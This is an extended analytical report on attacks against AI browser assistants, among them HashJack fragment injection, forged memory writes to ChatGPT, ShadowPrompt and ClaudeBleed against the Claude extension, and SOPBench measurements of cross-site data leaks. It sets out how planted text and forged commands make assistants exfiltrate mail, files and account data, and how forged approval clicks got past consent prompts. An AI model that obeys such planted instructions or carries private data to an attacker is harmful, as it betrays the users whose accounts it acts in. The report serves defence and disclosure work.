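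Checking the destination avoids this problem. Someone who opens a link to a question has given no reason for the assistant to send anything to an unknown server, so the software could block the request whatever it contains. This would have stopped CometJacking, but not the theft through the Reddit comment, where the assistant sent the data in a reply on Reddit itself. For cases like that, the software would have to track whether the assistant has read private data and, if it has, ask the user before letting it post anything.

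The attacker's server receives a POST request whose body is a block of encoded text. LayerX's instructions had the assistant run Python code to send it, but LayerX does not say whether that code ran on the user's machine or on Perplexity's. If it ran on Perplexity's, a company that filters its employees' traffic could not have caught the request, because the request would never have crossed the company's network.

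### Perplexity's two explanations

LayerX reported the flaw on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier* (Perrigo, 2025) reports a different account from a Perplexity spokesperson, who said that LayerX's report had been poorly worded, that LayerX had not answered requests for clarification and that Perplexity had "later identified the issue independently and patched it". The spokesperson also said nobody had exploited the flaw. Perplexity might have been able to check this in its logs, but the spokesperson did not explain how the company knew.

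Poor wording was probably only part of the problem. On 30 July, Cato Networks, a network-security company, had reported a different link attack on Comet. Bugcrowd, which handled the report for Perplexity, closed it as "Not Applicable" on 19 August, eight days before LayerX sent its own report. Cato supplied more scenarios, and on 10 October Perplexity rated the flaw critical and acknowledged that it had mishandled the case.

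### HashJack

*HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025) describes Cato's attack, which puts the attacker's instructions in the fragment, the part of a link after the # sign. The link leads to a genuine site, such as the user's bank, and the page loads as usual. When the user asks the assistant a question, the browser gives the model the full address along with the page's content, and the model may follow the instructions in the fragment. HashJack is an indirect prompt injection because the software passes the fragment on as background, not as the user's words, whereas the other two links carry forged commands.

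The attack requires the user to open the link and then ask the assistant something. Simonovich told Help Net Security that these extra steps make widespread exploitation unlikely (*New "HashJack" attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants*). But the usual advice to check a link's host name doesn't help, because the link does lead to the bank.

Simonovich tried six kinds of instruction on demonstration sites. Five made the assistant mislead the user, for example with a false support number, invented stock news, a wrong medicine dose or a link to a fake login page. The sixth told it to send the user's data to the attacker.

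| Product | Misleading answers | Data sent to the attacker | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Yes | Yes | Final fix on 18 November 2025 |
| Copilot in Edge | Yes, but Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link | No | Microsoft reported a fix on 27 October 2025 |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes, but Chrome often turned links into Google searches | No | "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", unresolved on 25 November 2025 |
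| Claude for Chrome | No | No | No fix needed |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | No | No fix needed |

In the Comet test, a user on a mock bank page asked about a loan. Comet then requested an attacker's address in the background, with details such as the customer's name, account number and transaction history in the query. Simonovich does not mention the data being encoded. LayerX had found that Perplexity's safeguards covered the assistant's memory of the user, so they may not have covered data from the open page or data sent in a web address.

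Simonovich does not say how many attempts produced these results. The negative result for Claude for Chrome is more reassuring than the one for Atlas, because Simonovich told Help Net Security that the Claude extension has no direct access to the fragment. There is no similar explanation for Atlas, so its result shows only that the tested prompts failed.

### What the bank and the vendor can see

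The bank's server receives the address without the fragment, so its logs do not contain the instructions. F5's *HashJack Attack Targets AI Browsers and Agentic AI Systems* notes that web application firewalls, which filter the requests a site receives, miss them too. The bank's rules about which scripts its page may load do not stop the attack either, because the attacker has not changed the page.

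Simonovich also writes that fragments never leave the browser, which is too strong. A model on the vendor's servers can only follow a fragment it has received, so the browser must send the fragment to the vendor, which can then inspect it. An email filter can also see the whole link if the attacker sends it by email. When Comet sends data to the attacker's server, a company can block the connection by its destination. Cato sells products that do this, so it has a commercial interest in the point, but the reasoning is sound.

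Perplexity may receive page addresses even when the user hasn't asked the assistant a question. A proposed class action filed on 27 November 2026 alleges that Comet sent the full address of each page to a Perplexity server, even for users who had turned off access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports that the court has not ruled on the claims.

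### Google's refusal and the case for dropping the fragment

Google reproduced HashJack within two days of Cato's report in August 2025 but declined to call it a vulnerability. According to Simonovich, Google regards misleading or even harmful answers as social engineering (deceiving a person) rather than a break in a security boundary. Google accepted only one bug, of low severity, in which Chrome sometimes failed to turn a generated link into a search.

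Google's position is easier to defend for an assistant that can only write text, as Gemini in Chrome did in these tests, because a user still had to believe the answer and act on it. When an assistant has browsing tools, whoever controls its output may also control its actions. In Comet, a similar fragment made the assistant send out account data with no further action by the user. Even without tools, a wrong medicine dose in the browser's own side panel, next to a genuine pharmacy page, is more convincing than the same claim on a stranger's website.

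The simplest fix is for the browser to remove the fragment before sending the address to the model. Unlike filtering hidden text on a page, this doesn't require recognising an attack, and most questions about a page don't depend on the fragment. Some web applications use the fragment to record which view the user has open. For those, the browser could send the page's content without the address.

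Removing the fragment would still leave the query. Many sites ignore query values they don't recognise, so an attacker could add instructions there to a genuine link and the page would load normally. The site's logs would then record the instructions, but they would still reach the model. Whoever writes a link can choose every part of the address, including the host name and the path, so a browser has to treat all of it as untrusted.

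One way to do this is to label each piece of text with its source, as Jordà recommends, and enforce the labels outside the model. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a system called INTACT that does this for page content. It records which party created each element of a page and shows the model one element at a time, so that text in one element cannot direct an action on another. In tests on 1,091 real web pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent.

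Iqbal cites crafted links as a real threat, but INTACT assumes that the attacker controls only content on a page and that the user's request is genuine. Such a system would treat a command from the Atlas address bar or a Comet link as the user's request. To protect against these links, the browser would have to record whether the user typed a command, pasted it or opened a link that contained it.

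## Forged commands to ChatGPT's memory and the Claude extension

In the Atlas and Comet link attacks, the user had to paste or open a link that contained the attacker's words. An attacker can also have a web page or another browser extension send a message directly to the assistant's service or extension. If the receiving program accepts the message as the user's, the attack doesn't require the model to read a hostile page.

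### A planted memory in ChatGPT

In February 2024, OpenAI introduced memory, a ChatGPT feature that can store notes about a user, such as a preferred writing style or project details, and use them in later chats. On 27 October 2025, the week after Atlas came out, LayerX reported that a hostile web page could add notes to this memory through cross-site request forgery.

The attack starts when a user who is logged in to ChatGPT follows a link to the attacker's page. The page triggers the forged request under the user's login, and ChatGPT's server saves the attacker's instructions as a memory. Nothing else happens until the user next sends ChatGPT a request, when the model receives the saved instructions along with it. eWeek's *ChatGPT Atlas Vulnerability Turns AI Browser Into Weapon* (2025) attributes the weakness to how AI browsers process web content, but in LayerX's account no model reads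 the attacker's page.

Because the memory belongs to the user's account, a note planted through a browser at home also influences chats on a computer at work. The note stays until the user deletes it in the settings, according to The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025). eWeek passed on advice to update or uninstall Atlas and to revoke existing logins. Those steps might prevent another forged request, but they would leave the planted note in place.

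LayerX illustrated the harm with a programmer who asked ChatGPT to write a script. Because of the planted memory, the script included lines that fetched more code from an outside server. LayerX calls this remote code execution, but ChatGPT only wrote the code, and the user still had to run it. ChatGPT also added a warning, which LayerX considered easy to miss. LayerX concedes that ChatGPT might block other attempts and gives no success rate.

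### What LayerX withheld and what OpenAI said

LayerX withheld the technical details that would let others repeat the attack, so its summary doesn't explain how the request got past the usual defences against forgery. If the hostile page submitted a form by POST, ChatGPT must have accepted a login cookie that browsers send with requests from other sites, and must not have required a valid anti-CSRF token. If the login cookie was marked SameSite=Lax, the attack would have needed a link that changed the memory when opened in a tab.

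A link could also have made ChatGPT's own page send the request. In *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, the security company Tenable reported that a link could put a question into ChatGPT's text box and submit it without the user's confirmation. If the question asked ChatGPT to remember something, the resulting request would carry a valid anti-CSRF token because it came from ChatGPT's own page, so the token would not stop the attack. As with CometJacking, preventing it would require the page to wait for the user to press Enter. LayerX's public summary is too general to show which of these routes its attack used.

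LayerX said it had reported the flaw to OpenAI, but its post includes no reply. eWeek cited only a general acknowledgement by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, that prompt injection remained unsolved. Fortune had published Stuckey's comments about Atlas on 23 October, four days before LayerX's report. Those comments mentioned Watch Mode, which helps users stay aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites. Watch Mode would not have caught the forged request, because the browser sends it without the agent. OpenAI could fix a forgery flaw on its servers even if prompt injection remained unsolved.

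### Why Atlas users seemed more exposed

The attack could affect ChatGPT users in any browser, because it relied on a ChatGPT login rather than a feature of Atlas. LayerX singled out Atlas for two reasons. Its users were logged in to ChatGPT by default, so a hostile page could almost always exploit a login. Atlas also blocked few malicious pages, which made its users more likely to reach one.

LayerX opened 103 malicious pages from the live web in Atlas, which blocked six of them (5.8%). In earlier runs of the same test, Edge blocked 53% and Chrome blocked 47%. LayerX concluded that Atlas users were "up to 90% more vulnerable". That figure seems to come from comparing the share of pages blocked, which was 89% lower for Atlas than for Edge. The share of pages that loaded was about twice as high in Atlas as in Edge, and 78% higher than in Chrome.

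The gap is large either way, but the test measured how well browsers recognise malicious pages in general, not how often the memory attack worked. LayerX sells browser security, so it also had a commercial interest in showing that a new browser protected its users poorly.

OpenAI has withdrawn Atlas, but forged memory commands could still be a problem because the memory feature is part of ChatGPT. BGR reported that OpenAI was also bringing some of Atlas's features to its ChatGPT extension for Chrome. An extension has to accept some messages from web pages and reject others, and Anthropic's Claude extension is an example of how this can go wrong.

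### ShadowPrompt

The Claude extension adds a side panel to Chrome where the user can give Claude tasks. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes its other main parts as a background program that directs the agent and scripts that the extension places in web pages to read them and click. Chrome lets an extension name websites whose pages may send it messages. Anthropic used this feature to demonstrate the product to new users. A page on one of those websites could send the extension a prompt, which the extension passed to Claude as the user's own request.

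In December 2025 Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi Security, found that any website could use this channel. Koi published the attack in March 2026 under the name ShadowPrompt. It depended on a chain of trust with five links:

1. The extension accepted prompts from every subdomain of claude.ai.
2. One subdomain hosted code from Arkose Labs, an outside company that supplies CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs.
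3. The current version of that code was sound, but an older version was still online at the same subdomain. Yomtov found it by trying earlier version numbers.
4. The older version accepted messages from any web page without checking the sender, and it displayed text from those messages as HTML. An attacker's page could therefore run its own script on the subdomain, a type of flaw called cross-site scripting (XSS).
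5. The attacker's script sent a prompt to the extension, which accepted it because of the subdomain's name.

The attacker's page loaded the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame, so the user only had to visit the page. In Koi's demonstration, the attacker obtained a lasting access token for the user's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. The requests would have looked to Google like the user's own, as in the Reddit attack.

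Under Chrome's same-origin policy, the CAPTCHA subdomain and claude.ai are different origins, so a script on the subdomain could not have read the user's chats on claude.ai. But the extension let the same script order Claude to act on any site where the user was logged in.

A rule that covers all subdomains also gets riskier as a company adds more of them. If each of *n* subdomains has an independent probability *p* of containing a script flaw, the probability that at least one does is

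*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each subdomain independently has a 2% chance of a flaw, for example, twenty subdomains have a 33% chance of at least one. The real probabilities are unknown and probably not independent, but an attacker needs only one weak subdomain, and the company may not have written the code that runs on it.

Yomtov reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic released a fix that made the extension accept messages only from exactly `https://claude.ai`. Koi advises users to run version 1.0.41 or later. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because the CAPTCHA flaw still put users of older versions at risk. Arkose Labs fixed that flaw on 19 February. Koi, which sells tools for monitoring browser extensions, praised Anthropic's speed.

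### Why an exact origin was not enough

The Claude extension treated where a message came from as proof of who wrote it, and so did the ChatGPT server, according to LayerX. A login cookie shows that a request came from a browser where the user had logged in, and a matching domain shows which site's page sent a message, but neither shows that a person wrote the message or meant to send it.

Anthropic's fix for ShadowPrompt limited the Claude extension to accepting messages from one origin, claude.ai. In April 2026 LayerX found a way to exploit that origin, in an attack called ClaudeBleed. Browser extensions can run scripts inside web pages, and a script that another extension runs inside claude.ai has that page's origin. According to LayerX, the Claude extension checked the origin but could not distinguish the site's own scripts from another extension's. LayerX's test extension made Claude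 share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, send email and copy code from a private GitHub repository.

Claude was supposed to ask the user before such actions. LayerX's extension bypassed this safeguard by repeatedly sending approval messages through the same channel as the commands. It also changed the labels on web pages so that a sensitive action looked harmless to Claude.

LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April. Anthropic replied that it already knew of the problem and that an upcoming version would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that part but added approval prompts in the side panel. LayerX could still give commands when the extension was in a mode that acts without asking, and found a way to start such a session even for users who had not chosen that mode. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment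 from CyberScoop, which covered the attack in *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension allowed 'any' other plugin to hijack victims' AI*.

Anthropic then limited what outside scripts could make the extension do. According to The Hacker News (2026), in May scripts could no longer supply their own prompts and could only start one of nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. Clicking a certain part of a claude.ai page started the task, but the security company Manifold found that the extension did not check whether a person or a script had clicked.

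This forged click gave an attacker much less power than ShadowPrompt, because Anthropic, not the attacker, had written the tasks. In the default mode, the user also had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had chosen to let Claude act without asking, the task ran immediately. Manifold classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, but it was a forged command, because the attacker planted a click that the extension took for the user's.

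Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80 itself and found the problem still unpatched as of 14 July. Version 1.0.81 followed on 16 July, but Punto Informatico's *Claude per Chrome consente di eseguire azioni pericolose* left open whether it contained a fix.

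### The Gemini panel in Chrome

Chrome's Gemini panel, which comes from a different company and has a different design, also had a flaw. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an extension could run its own script in the panel. The extension needed only a basic permission to alter web traffic, the kind ad blockers use.

The panel displayed the same Gemini web application that users can open in an ordinary tab. Chrome deliberately lets extensions alter the application in a tab, where it has no special access. In the panel, Chrome gave the application access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone. The address was the same in both places, so no one could tell from the origin alone whether an extension's script was about to gain that access. Once the user opened the panel, the attacker's script could use it without further action.

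Unit 42's attack went further than a forged command because the script used the panel's powers directly, without needing Gemini to follow an instruction. The attack supports the lesson about origins but is little evidence of how a model should treat messages. Unit 42 reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026. SANS, a security training organisation, lists 143.0.7499.192 as the first safe version of Chrome. Palo Alto Networks sells a browser that it advertises as protection against such attacks.

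All the attacks through extensions require a malicious extension in the user's browser, and an extension that can run scripts on claude.ai can already do harm there. Unit 42 acknowledges that security researchers often find such attacks uninteresting for this reason. But extensions can turn malicious after installation, when their makers sell them or attackers take them over. An assistant can also let a malicious extension do damage beyond the sites it has permission to access, reaching the user's mail, files or camera.

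### Checking that the user gave the command

The table shows what each defence would have done, judging by how the attacks worked. This assumes that the memory attack used an ordinary forged request rather than a link that made ChatGPT's own page submit a prompt.

| Defence | ChatGPT memory attack | ShadowPrompt | Script from another extension on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-CSRF token | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
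| Exact-origin check | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Fresh approval in the assistant's own panel | Stops it if the server requires approval for new memories | Stops it | Stops it unless the attacker can bypass the panel |
| Visible, reversible memory | Limits how long it lasts | No effect on immediate actions | No effect on immediate actions |

Every server address that changes something for the user, including the one that saves memories, should require an anti-CSRF token. The token doesn't help with ShadowPrompt because the forged prompt went from a web page to an extension inside the browser. The extension has to check the sender instead. If it accepts messages only from an exact origin, it keeps out all ordinary websites, as long as the permitted site has no flaw that lets attackers run scripts on it.

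Requiring a user gesture, such as a click, for each new command is a better test of whether a person is involved. Browsers mark whether a click came from the user or from a script, and Manifold says one line of code could make the Claude extension reject scripted clicks. But a real click on a web page is weak evidence of consent, since a hostile script in the page can change what a button appears to do.

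The assistant's side panel is a better place to ask for approval. LayerX notes that an ordinary extension cannot press buttons there, because Chrome isolates the panel from web pages and other extensions. Each approval should also cover only one action and expire after use, as LayerX recommends, so that an attacker cannot reuse it. LayerX also proposes signing messages between the page and the extension. This would help less if the page had access to the signing key, because a hostile script in the page might be able to use it too.

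Claude Dispatch let users send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude's desktop program. *ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, 2026) describes how a malicious extension that controlled claude.ai used Dispatch to send the desktop agent four prompts. The "Allow" buttons were on the web page, so the extension could click them too. When Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar package, the extension sent a reassuring prompt written as if by the user. The package then opened the computer's calculator, a harmless proof that the attacker could run programs. The attack could also target a different computer from the one with the extension, as long as both used the same Claude account.

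Weizman, who works at Forever Security, concludes that a logged-in web session is "not, by itself, evidence that the user authorized a command". Anthropic accepted the report as valid and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October 2026. Weizman warns that other Claude features also let a web session direct an agent on the user's machine.

Checking the assistant's actions against the user's request doesn't solve this problem. In August 2026 Anthropic made the extension generally available on all paid plans and added a classifier, a program trained to sort safe actions from unsafe ones, to its approval process. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the extension now automatically approves actions that the classifier judges to be safe and in line with the user's request, though users can switch this off. The classifier can catch an instruction planted on a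 page because the resulting action doesn't fit the user's task. If the task itself is forged, the classifier compares the action with the attacker's request. It might still block something plainly dangerous, but reading the user's mail would match a forged request to do so.

Memory needs a further safeguard because one forged write can affect many later chats. Whenever ChatGPT saves a memory, it could show a notice that names the conversation behind it and lets the user undo the save. A forged request that bypassed the chat would have no source conversation, so the server could hold the memory until the user confirmed it. If a link had submitted a prompt through ChatGPT's own page, the notice would name a conversation that the user had never meant to start.

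## Two experiments on the same-origin policy

Brave's Reddit attack and LayerX's web-page game both worked because the same-origin policy restricts scripts but not an assistant that reads several sites for the user. In 2026, two academic groups studied this gap across products. One examined what each assistant could read and do. The other measured how often assistants carried private data from one site to another, and also built a defence.

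### Seven browsers and a page about Alice

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browser assistants in late January and early February 2026. They assumed that some attack would eventually get past the model, and examined what the rest of the browser would then prevent instead of looking for clever prompt injections.

The researchers' test pages each stated a different fact about a person named Alice. One page said she likes cats. It also contained a frame, which displays a second web page inside the first, and the framed page said she likes horses. The researchers asked the assistant which animals Alice likes. If the answer mentioned horses, the assistant had read the framed page. They ran the test with both pages on the same origin and again with the framed page on a different one. They used similar pages to test whether the assistant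 read other tabs, hidden text and passwords.

The table gives the results that matter most for theft between sites. Atlas has two rows because its Agent Mode, which could click and type, behaved differently from its ordinary chat.

| Assistant | Reads a framed page from another origin | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into a page when the user asks | Uses past chats in other tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
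| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | After permission to enter Agent Mode | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes |

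The researchers recorded a "yes" after one success, and a "no" only after at least three further attempts in new chats. The "no" entries are weaker evidence because the researchers often could not tell whether the software prevented an action or the model declined it, and a different prompt might change the model's answer.

An attacker can steal data from another site only if the assistant can read that site and send the data out. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could do both. Copilot read other tabs without asking, but it could not type into a page.

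Firefox had the most restrictive design. When the user clicked a summary button, the browser composed a prompt from the page's own text, left out any frames and showed the prompt to the user. The assistant never received the frames' contents, so nothing an attacker wrote on the page could make it reveal them.

Claude for Chrome had the widest powers. It could run its own JavaScript in a page and in frames from other origins. It and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots. When the researchers asked Claude, Gemini, Comet and Atlas in Agent Mode to do whatever a test page instructed, only Atlas complied. The refusals came from the models, so the other three products' protection depended on the models continuing to refuse.

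### The theft from a framed page in Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the complete theft only on Atlas. The attacker's page loaded a page from another origin in a frame, and the user asked for a summary. The attacker used planted text to instruct the assistant to include the framed page in the summary and type the summary into a form. The form then submitted automatically, so the attacker's server received text that a script on the attacker's page could not have read.

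The site in the frame would have received only a request to load its page. Many sites can protect themselves by telling browsers not to display their pages inside other sites. A login cookie marked SameSite=Lax also helps, because the framed page then loads without the user's login.

These measures don't help when the framed page is the attacker. The researchers also made this version work on Atlas, where the framed page stole text from the page around it. The University of Washington compares it to an advertisement on an email site that takes information from the user's messages. The user has opened the mailbox directly, so the browser sends the login cookie as usual, and the email site receives no suspicious request. The site could stop showing advertisements from other companies, but it would be better for the browser to prevent the frame's text from directing what the assistant does with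 the mailbox.

OpenAI declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. The objection has some merit, because the planted text was a simplified stand-in for a real attack, and the experiment does not establish that an ordinary request for a summary would have exposed an Atlas user. But it does show that once the model followed the text, nothing else in the browser stopped the theft. OpenAI could have added a barrier between the frame and the page without waiting for a more persuasive injection.

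The researchers gave all the vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft gave substantive replies. The paper lists Perplexity among the companies that had not answered, but the University of Washington's later account says that Perplexity declined the report, while Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Microsoft funded part of the research through gifts. Its Edge browser came out among the less risky products, but the paper also identifies Copilot as the only assistant that freely read tabs from different origins.

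In the paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On their project page, they only advise caution, especially with Claude for Chrome, and describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as having more limited features but stronger security.

### Memory that mixes sites

Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet for all the animals Alice likes. It listed sheep, pigs, cows, fish, cats, horses and koalas, which it had read about on separate test pages. The text of one page mentioned pigs if the visitor had a certain cookie and cows otherwise, so no single view contained both. Comet merged the two versions, and its answer did not show where each animal came from.

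Atlas and Gemini also combined facts from different domains, though not reliably. An attacker could exploit this without any prompt injection. Suppose a user visits a fake bank site that displays a false telephone number. The assistant may recognise the site as fraudulent at the time but later confuse the number in its memory with the real bank's. When the user asks how to call the bank, the assistant could give the false number. Roesner and Kohlbrenner present this as a likely consequence of the mixing they observed, but they did not carry out the attack.

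An assistant's memory can also preserve an injected instruction. The University of Washington gives the example of a Reddit page that tells the assistant to post the user's bank number the next time it visits Reddit. The model might refuse at first but follow the instruction later if its memory no longer records where the instruction came from. In later work, the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab found that attacks that planted text in agents' memory files could succeed in both current and future sessions, though success varied by system, model and objective.

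An anti-CSRF token could help against LayerX's memory attack on ChatGPT, but not here, because the assistant itself saves what it read and its request is genuine. The browser would have to store each memory with its source and keep that source when the assistant condenses several memories into one. Even then, the false telephone number would do harm unless the assistant showed the user where the number came from.

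### Designs that keep sites apart

Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest several ways to make browsers safer. A browser could run a separate assistant for each origin, or record the source of everything the assistant reads and limit where that information can go. It could reserve certain sensitive actions for the user by asking for them in a part of the window the assistant cannot control. They also want a clearly defined interface between websites and assistants, better ways to infer what the user intended, and common rules across browsers.

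Trail of Bits turned the idea of limiting information flow into a concrete rule. The browser keeps a list, *C*, of the origins whose pages or files have entered the conversation. The assistant may then send requests to

- any origin, if *C* is empty
- that origin only, if *C* contains one
- no origin, if *C* contains two or more

The last case is strict because the browser cannot determine which of the origins influenced the model's output. Trail of Bits would also treat a web search as a source with many origins, and permit a search only while *C* is empty.

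This rule would have stopped the Reddit theft as soon as the assistant tried to leave Reddit for the user's account page. The browser can apply the rule without using a model, so planted text cannot influence the decision. But the rule would also stop the assistant from comparing prices at two shops, because it could not open the second shop's site.

Trail of Bits had reason to restrict requests instead of examining their contents. In one test, an assistant could visit only approved domains. The researchers had it request a made-up subdomain of an approved site, with the stolen data in its name. The browser had to look up that name before connecting, so anyone able to watch the unencrypted lookup could read the data, even if the page did not exist.

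As a more immediate measure, Trail of Bits recommends running the assistant's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. The user could log in there when a task required it. This protects every account the user doesn't log in to in that browser, but data could still leak between two accounts opened for the same task.

### SOPBench

Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed which assistants could carry data between sites, but not how often an attack would make them do it. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published SOPBench, a benchmark for measuring this. In most of its tests, the user visits two sites one after the other, without frames, and the assistant's record of the conversation connects them.

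In a typical run, the user asks the assistant to do something on a page with private information, such as a pharmacy account. The user then opens a page on another origin, such as a GitHub discussion, and asks the assistant to write a harmless reply. An attacker has planted an instruction in the discussion to include the pharmacy information in the reply. If the assistant follows the instruction, it sends the information to a site the user never meant to share it with.

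The benchmark has ten kinds of source page: shopping, banking, airlines, email, calendars, messages, human resources, documents, insurance and pharmacies. The destinations imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Each of the 50 combinations pairs one kind of private data with one place where it could leak. GPT-5.4 generated most of the pages, so no real person's data was at risk and nothing reached a live service.

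Wang and colleagues counted a run as a violation only if the text written to the destination exactly matched the data the planted instruction requested. By this measure, an assistant that disclosed half of an address or paraphrased a prescription would count as safe. The published rates therefore probably understate how often private information leaked.

The researchers tested Comet, Atlas, the open-source browser BrowserOS, and two older research systems, VisualWebArena and SeeAct. The table shows results for attacks they wrote by hand. The averages and totals are calculated from the rates and counts they published for each combination.

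| Browser and model | Destination | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS, GPT-5.4 | Reddit | 3–42%, average 20% |
| BrowserOS, GPT-5.4 | Google Forms | 81–100%, average 98% |
| Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All five | 92 of 150 runs (61%) |
| Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro | All five | 100 of 150 runs (67%) |
| ChatGPT Atlas, GPT-5.5 | All five | 99 of 150 runs (66%) |

Comet's total with GPT-5.4 fell between its totals with the other two models. These results are also relevant to OpenAI's objection to the Washington study. The Atlas user in SOPBench asked for an ordinary task, and planted text still made the browser copy private data in about two thirds of the runs. The pages were artificial, but the test covered the attack from the planted instruction to the disclosure of the data.

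Results for individual combinations are much less informative. BrowserOS had 100 runs per combination, but Comet and Atlas required manual work and had only three. If an assistant's true violation rate were two thirds, it would leak in all three runs about 30% of the time and in none about 4% of the time. The difference between three out of three for banking and one out of three for insurance could therefore easily be chance. Even for all 150 runs together, a standard 95% interval around the Atlas result is roughly 58% to 74%, if the runs were independent. The figures are not good evidence that either Comet or Atlas is safer than the other.

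Atlas leaked data in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms but in 12 of 30 on GitHub, a difference large enough to take seriously. A likely reason is that forms exist to collect information. The user has asked the assistant to fill in the form, and the attacker, who owns it, can add a question that asks for private data. A request for someone's pharmacy records looks more out of place in a software discussion.

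A persistent attacker would probably achieve higher success rates than these. Wang and colleagues also used one language model to rewrite the planted text repeatedly and another to score how well each version worked. This raised the average success rate for BrowserOS and GPT-5.4 on Reddit from 20% to just over half. They did not try this method against Comet or Atlas, again because each attempt would have required manual work.

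BrowserOS was also tested on a small set of saved copies of real pages. With GPT-5.4, the rates ranged from 40% to 98%, which suggests that the high rates were not due only to the generated pages. However, saved copies lack the changing content and login checks of a live site.

### The 100% rate without an attacker

In one SOPBench setting, BrowserOS moved data between origins in every run, although nobody had planted an instruction. As in the Washington study, the destination page displayed a private page in a frame. The user asked the assistant to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box on it, and the summary included the private text.

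How far this counts as a failure of the assistant is debatable, since the user asked for a summary of everything on the page and the framed text was visibly part of it. Wang and colleagues count it as a violation because the user did not explicitly ask to move data from one site to the other. A filter for planted instructions could not have helped, because there were none.

The 100% rate applies only to this arrangement. When the assistant visited the two sites one after the other and the destination contained no planted text, the researchers observed no violations. The framed arrangement is less common on the real web than in the benchmark, because sites with private data often block other sites from framing them.

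### Tabs in the new ChatGPT extension

OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas, so the Atlas results describe a browser that people can no longer use. In October 2026, however, OpenAI gave its ChatGPT extension for Chrome similar abilities. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, the extension can read open tabs, and in its Work mode it can fill in forms and send messages on sites where the user is logged in.

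By default, ChatGPT asks before it works with each new site, according to OpenAI's documentation as reported in SMARTmania's *ChatGPT nyní umí nahlížet do záložek v prohlížeči*. This helps against a planted instruction to open the user's mailbox during an unrelated task. It would help less in a SOPBench run, where the user has a genuine task on both sites and would approve both. For example, a user who lets ChatGPT work on a pharmacy site and on GitHub has not necessarily agreed to let pharmacy data appear on GitHub.

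### How SOPGuard follows data between sites

Wang and colleagues designed a defence called SOPGuard to check this kind of transfer and built it into BrowserOS. SOPGuard labels what the assistant reads with the page's origin, carries the labels over to whatever the model writes from that content, and compares them with the destination before the assistant types anything into a page.

Suppose a user named Ana asks the assistant when her order from a shop will arrive. She then opens a forum and asks it to confirm a meeting time. A planted comment on the forum tells anyone who replies to mention where their next parcel is going. SOPGuard keeps a table of labelled text alongside the conversation:

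| Entry | Text | Origin labels | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order page: "14 Mill Lane, arriving Friday" | Shop | Read directly |
| 2 | Answer to Ana: "Your parcel reaches Mill Lane on Friday" | Shop | Entry 1 |
| 3 | Forum discussion with the planted comment | Forum | Read directly |
| 4 | Draft reply: "Six o'clock suits me. My parcel is going to Mill Lane." | Shop, forum | Entries 2 and 3 |

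For entries 1 and 3, ordinary program code takes the origin from the page's address. The model's own writing has no address, so SOPGuard asks the model which earlier entries it used. If *J* is the set of those entries and *Oⱼ* is the set of labels on entry *j*, the new text receives

*O = ⋃ Oⱼ, for all j in J*

When the assistant is about to type the reply, SOPGuard compares *O* with the forum's origin, *d*. It interrupts the assistant if

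*there is a label o in O such that o ≠ d*

The shop's label meets this condition. Ana sees a pop-up saying that the assistant is about to write data from the shop's origin into the forum's, and she can approve or deny the write. If the draft had contained only the meeting time, it would have carried only the forum's label and gone through without a pop-up.

A simpler system could label each new piece of text with every origin in the conversation. This would resemble the Trail of Bits rule and would not depend on the model to identify its sources. But Ana would also get a warning for the harmless reply, because she had visited the shop earlier. SOPGuard avoids such false alarms by relying on the model to identify which text it used.

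With SOPGuard, the violation rate in BrowserOS fell to 0.00 both with and without planted instructions. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. The largest percentage increase raised the average time from about 55 seconds to 58. The additional model calls also cost money.

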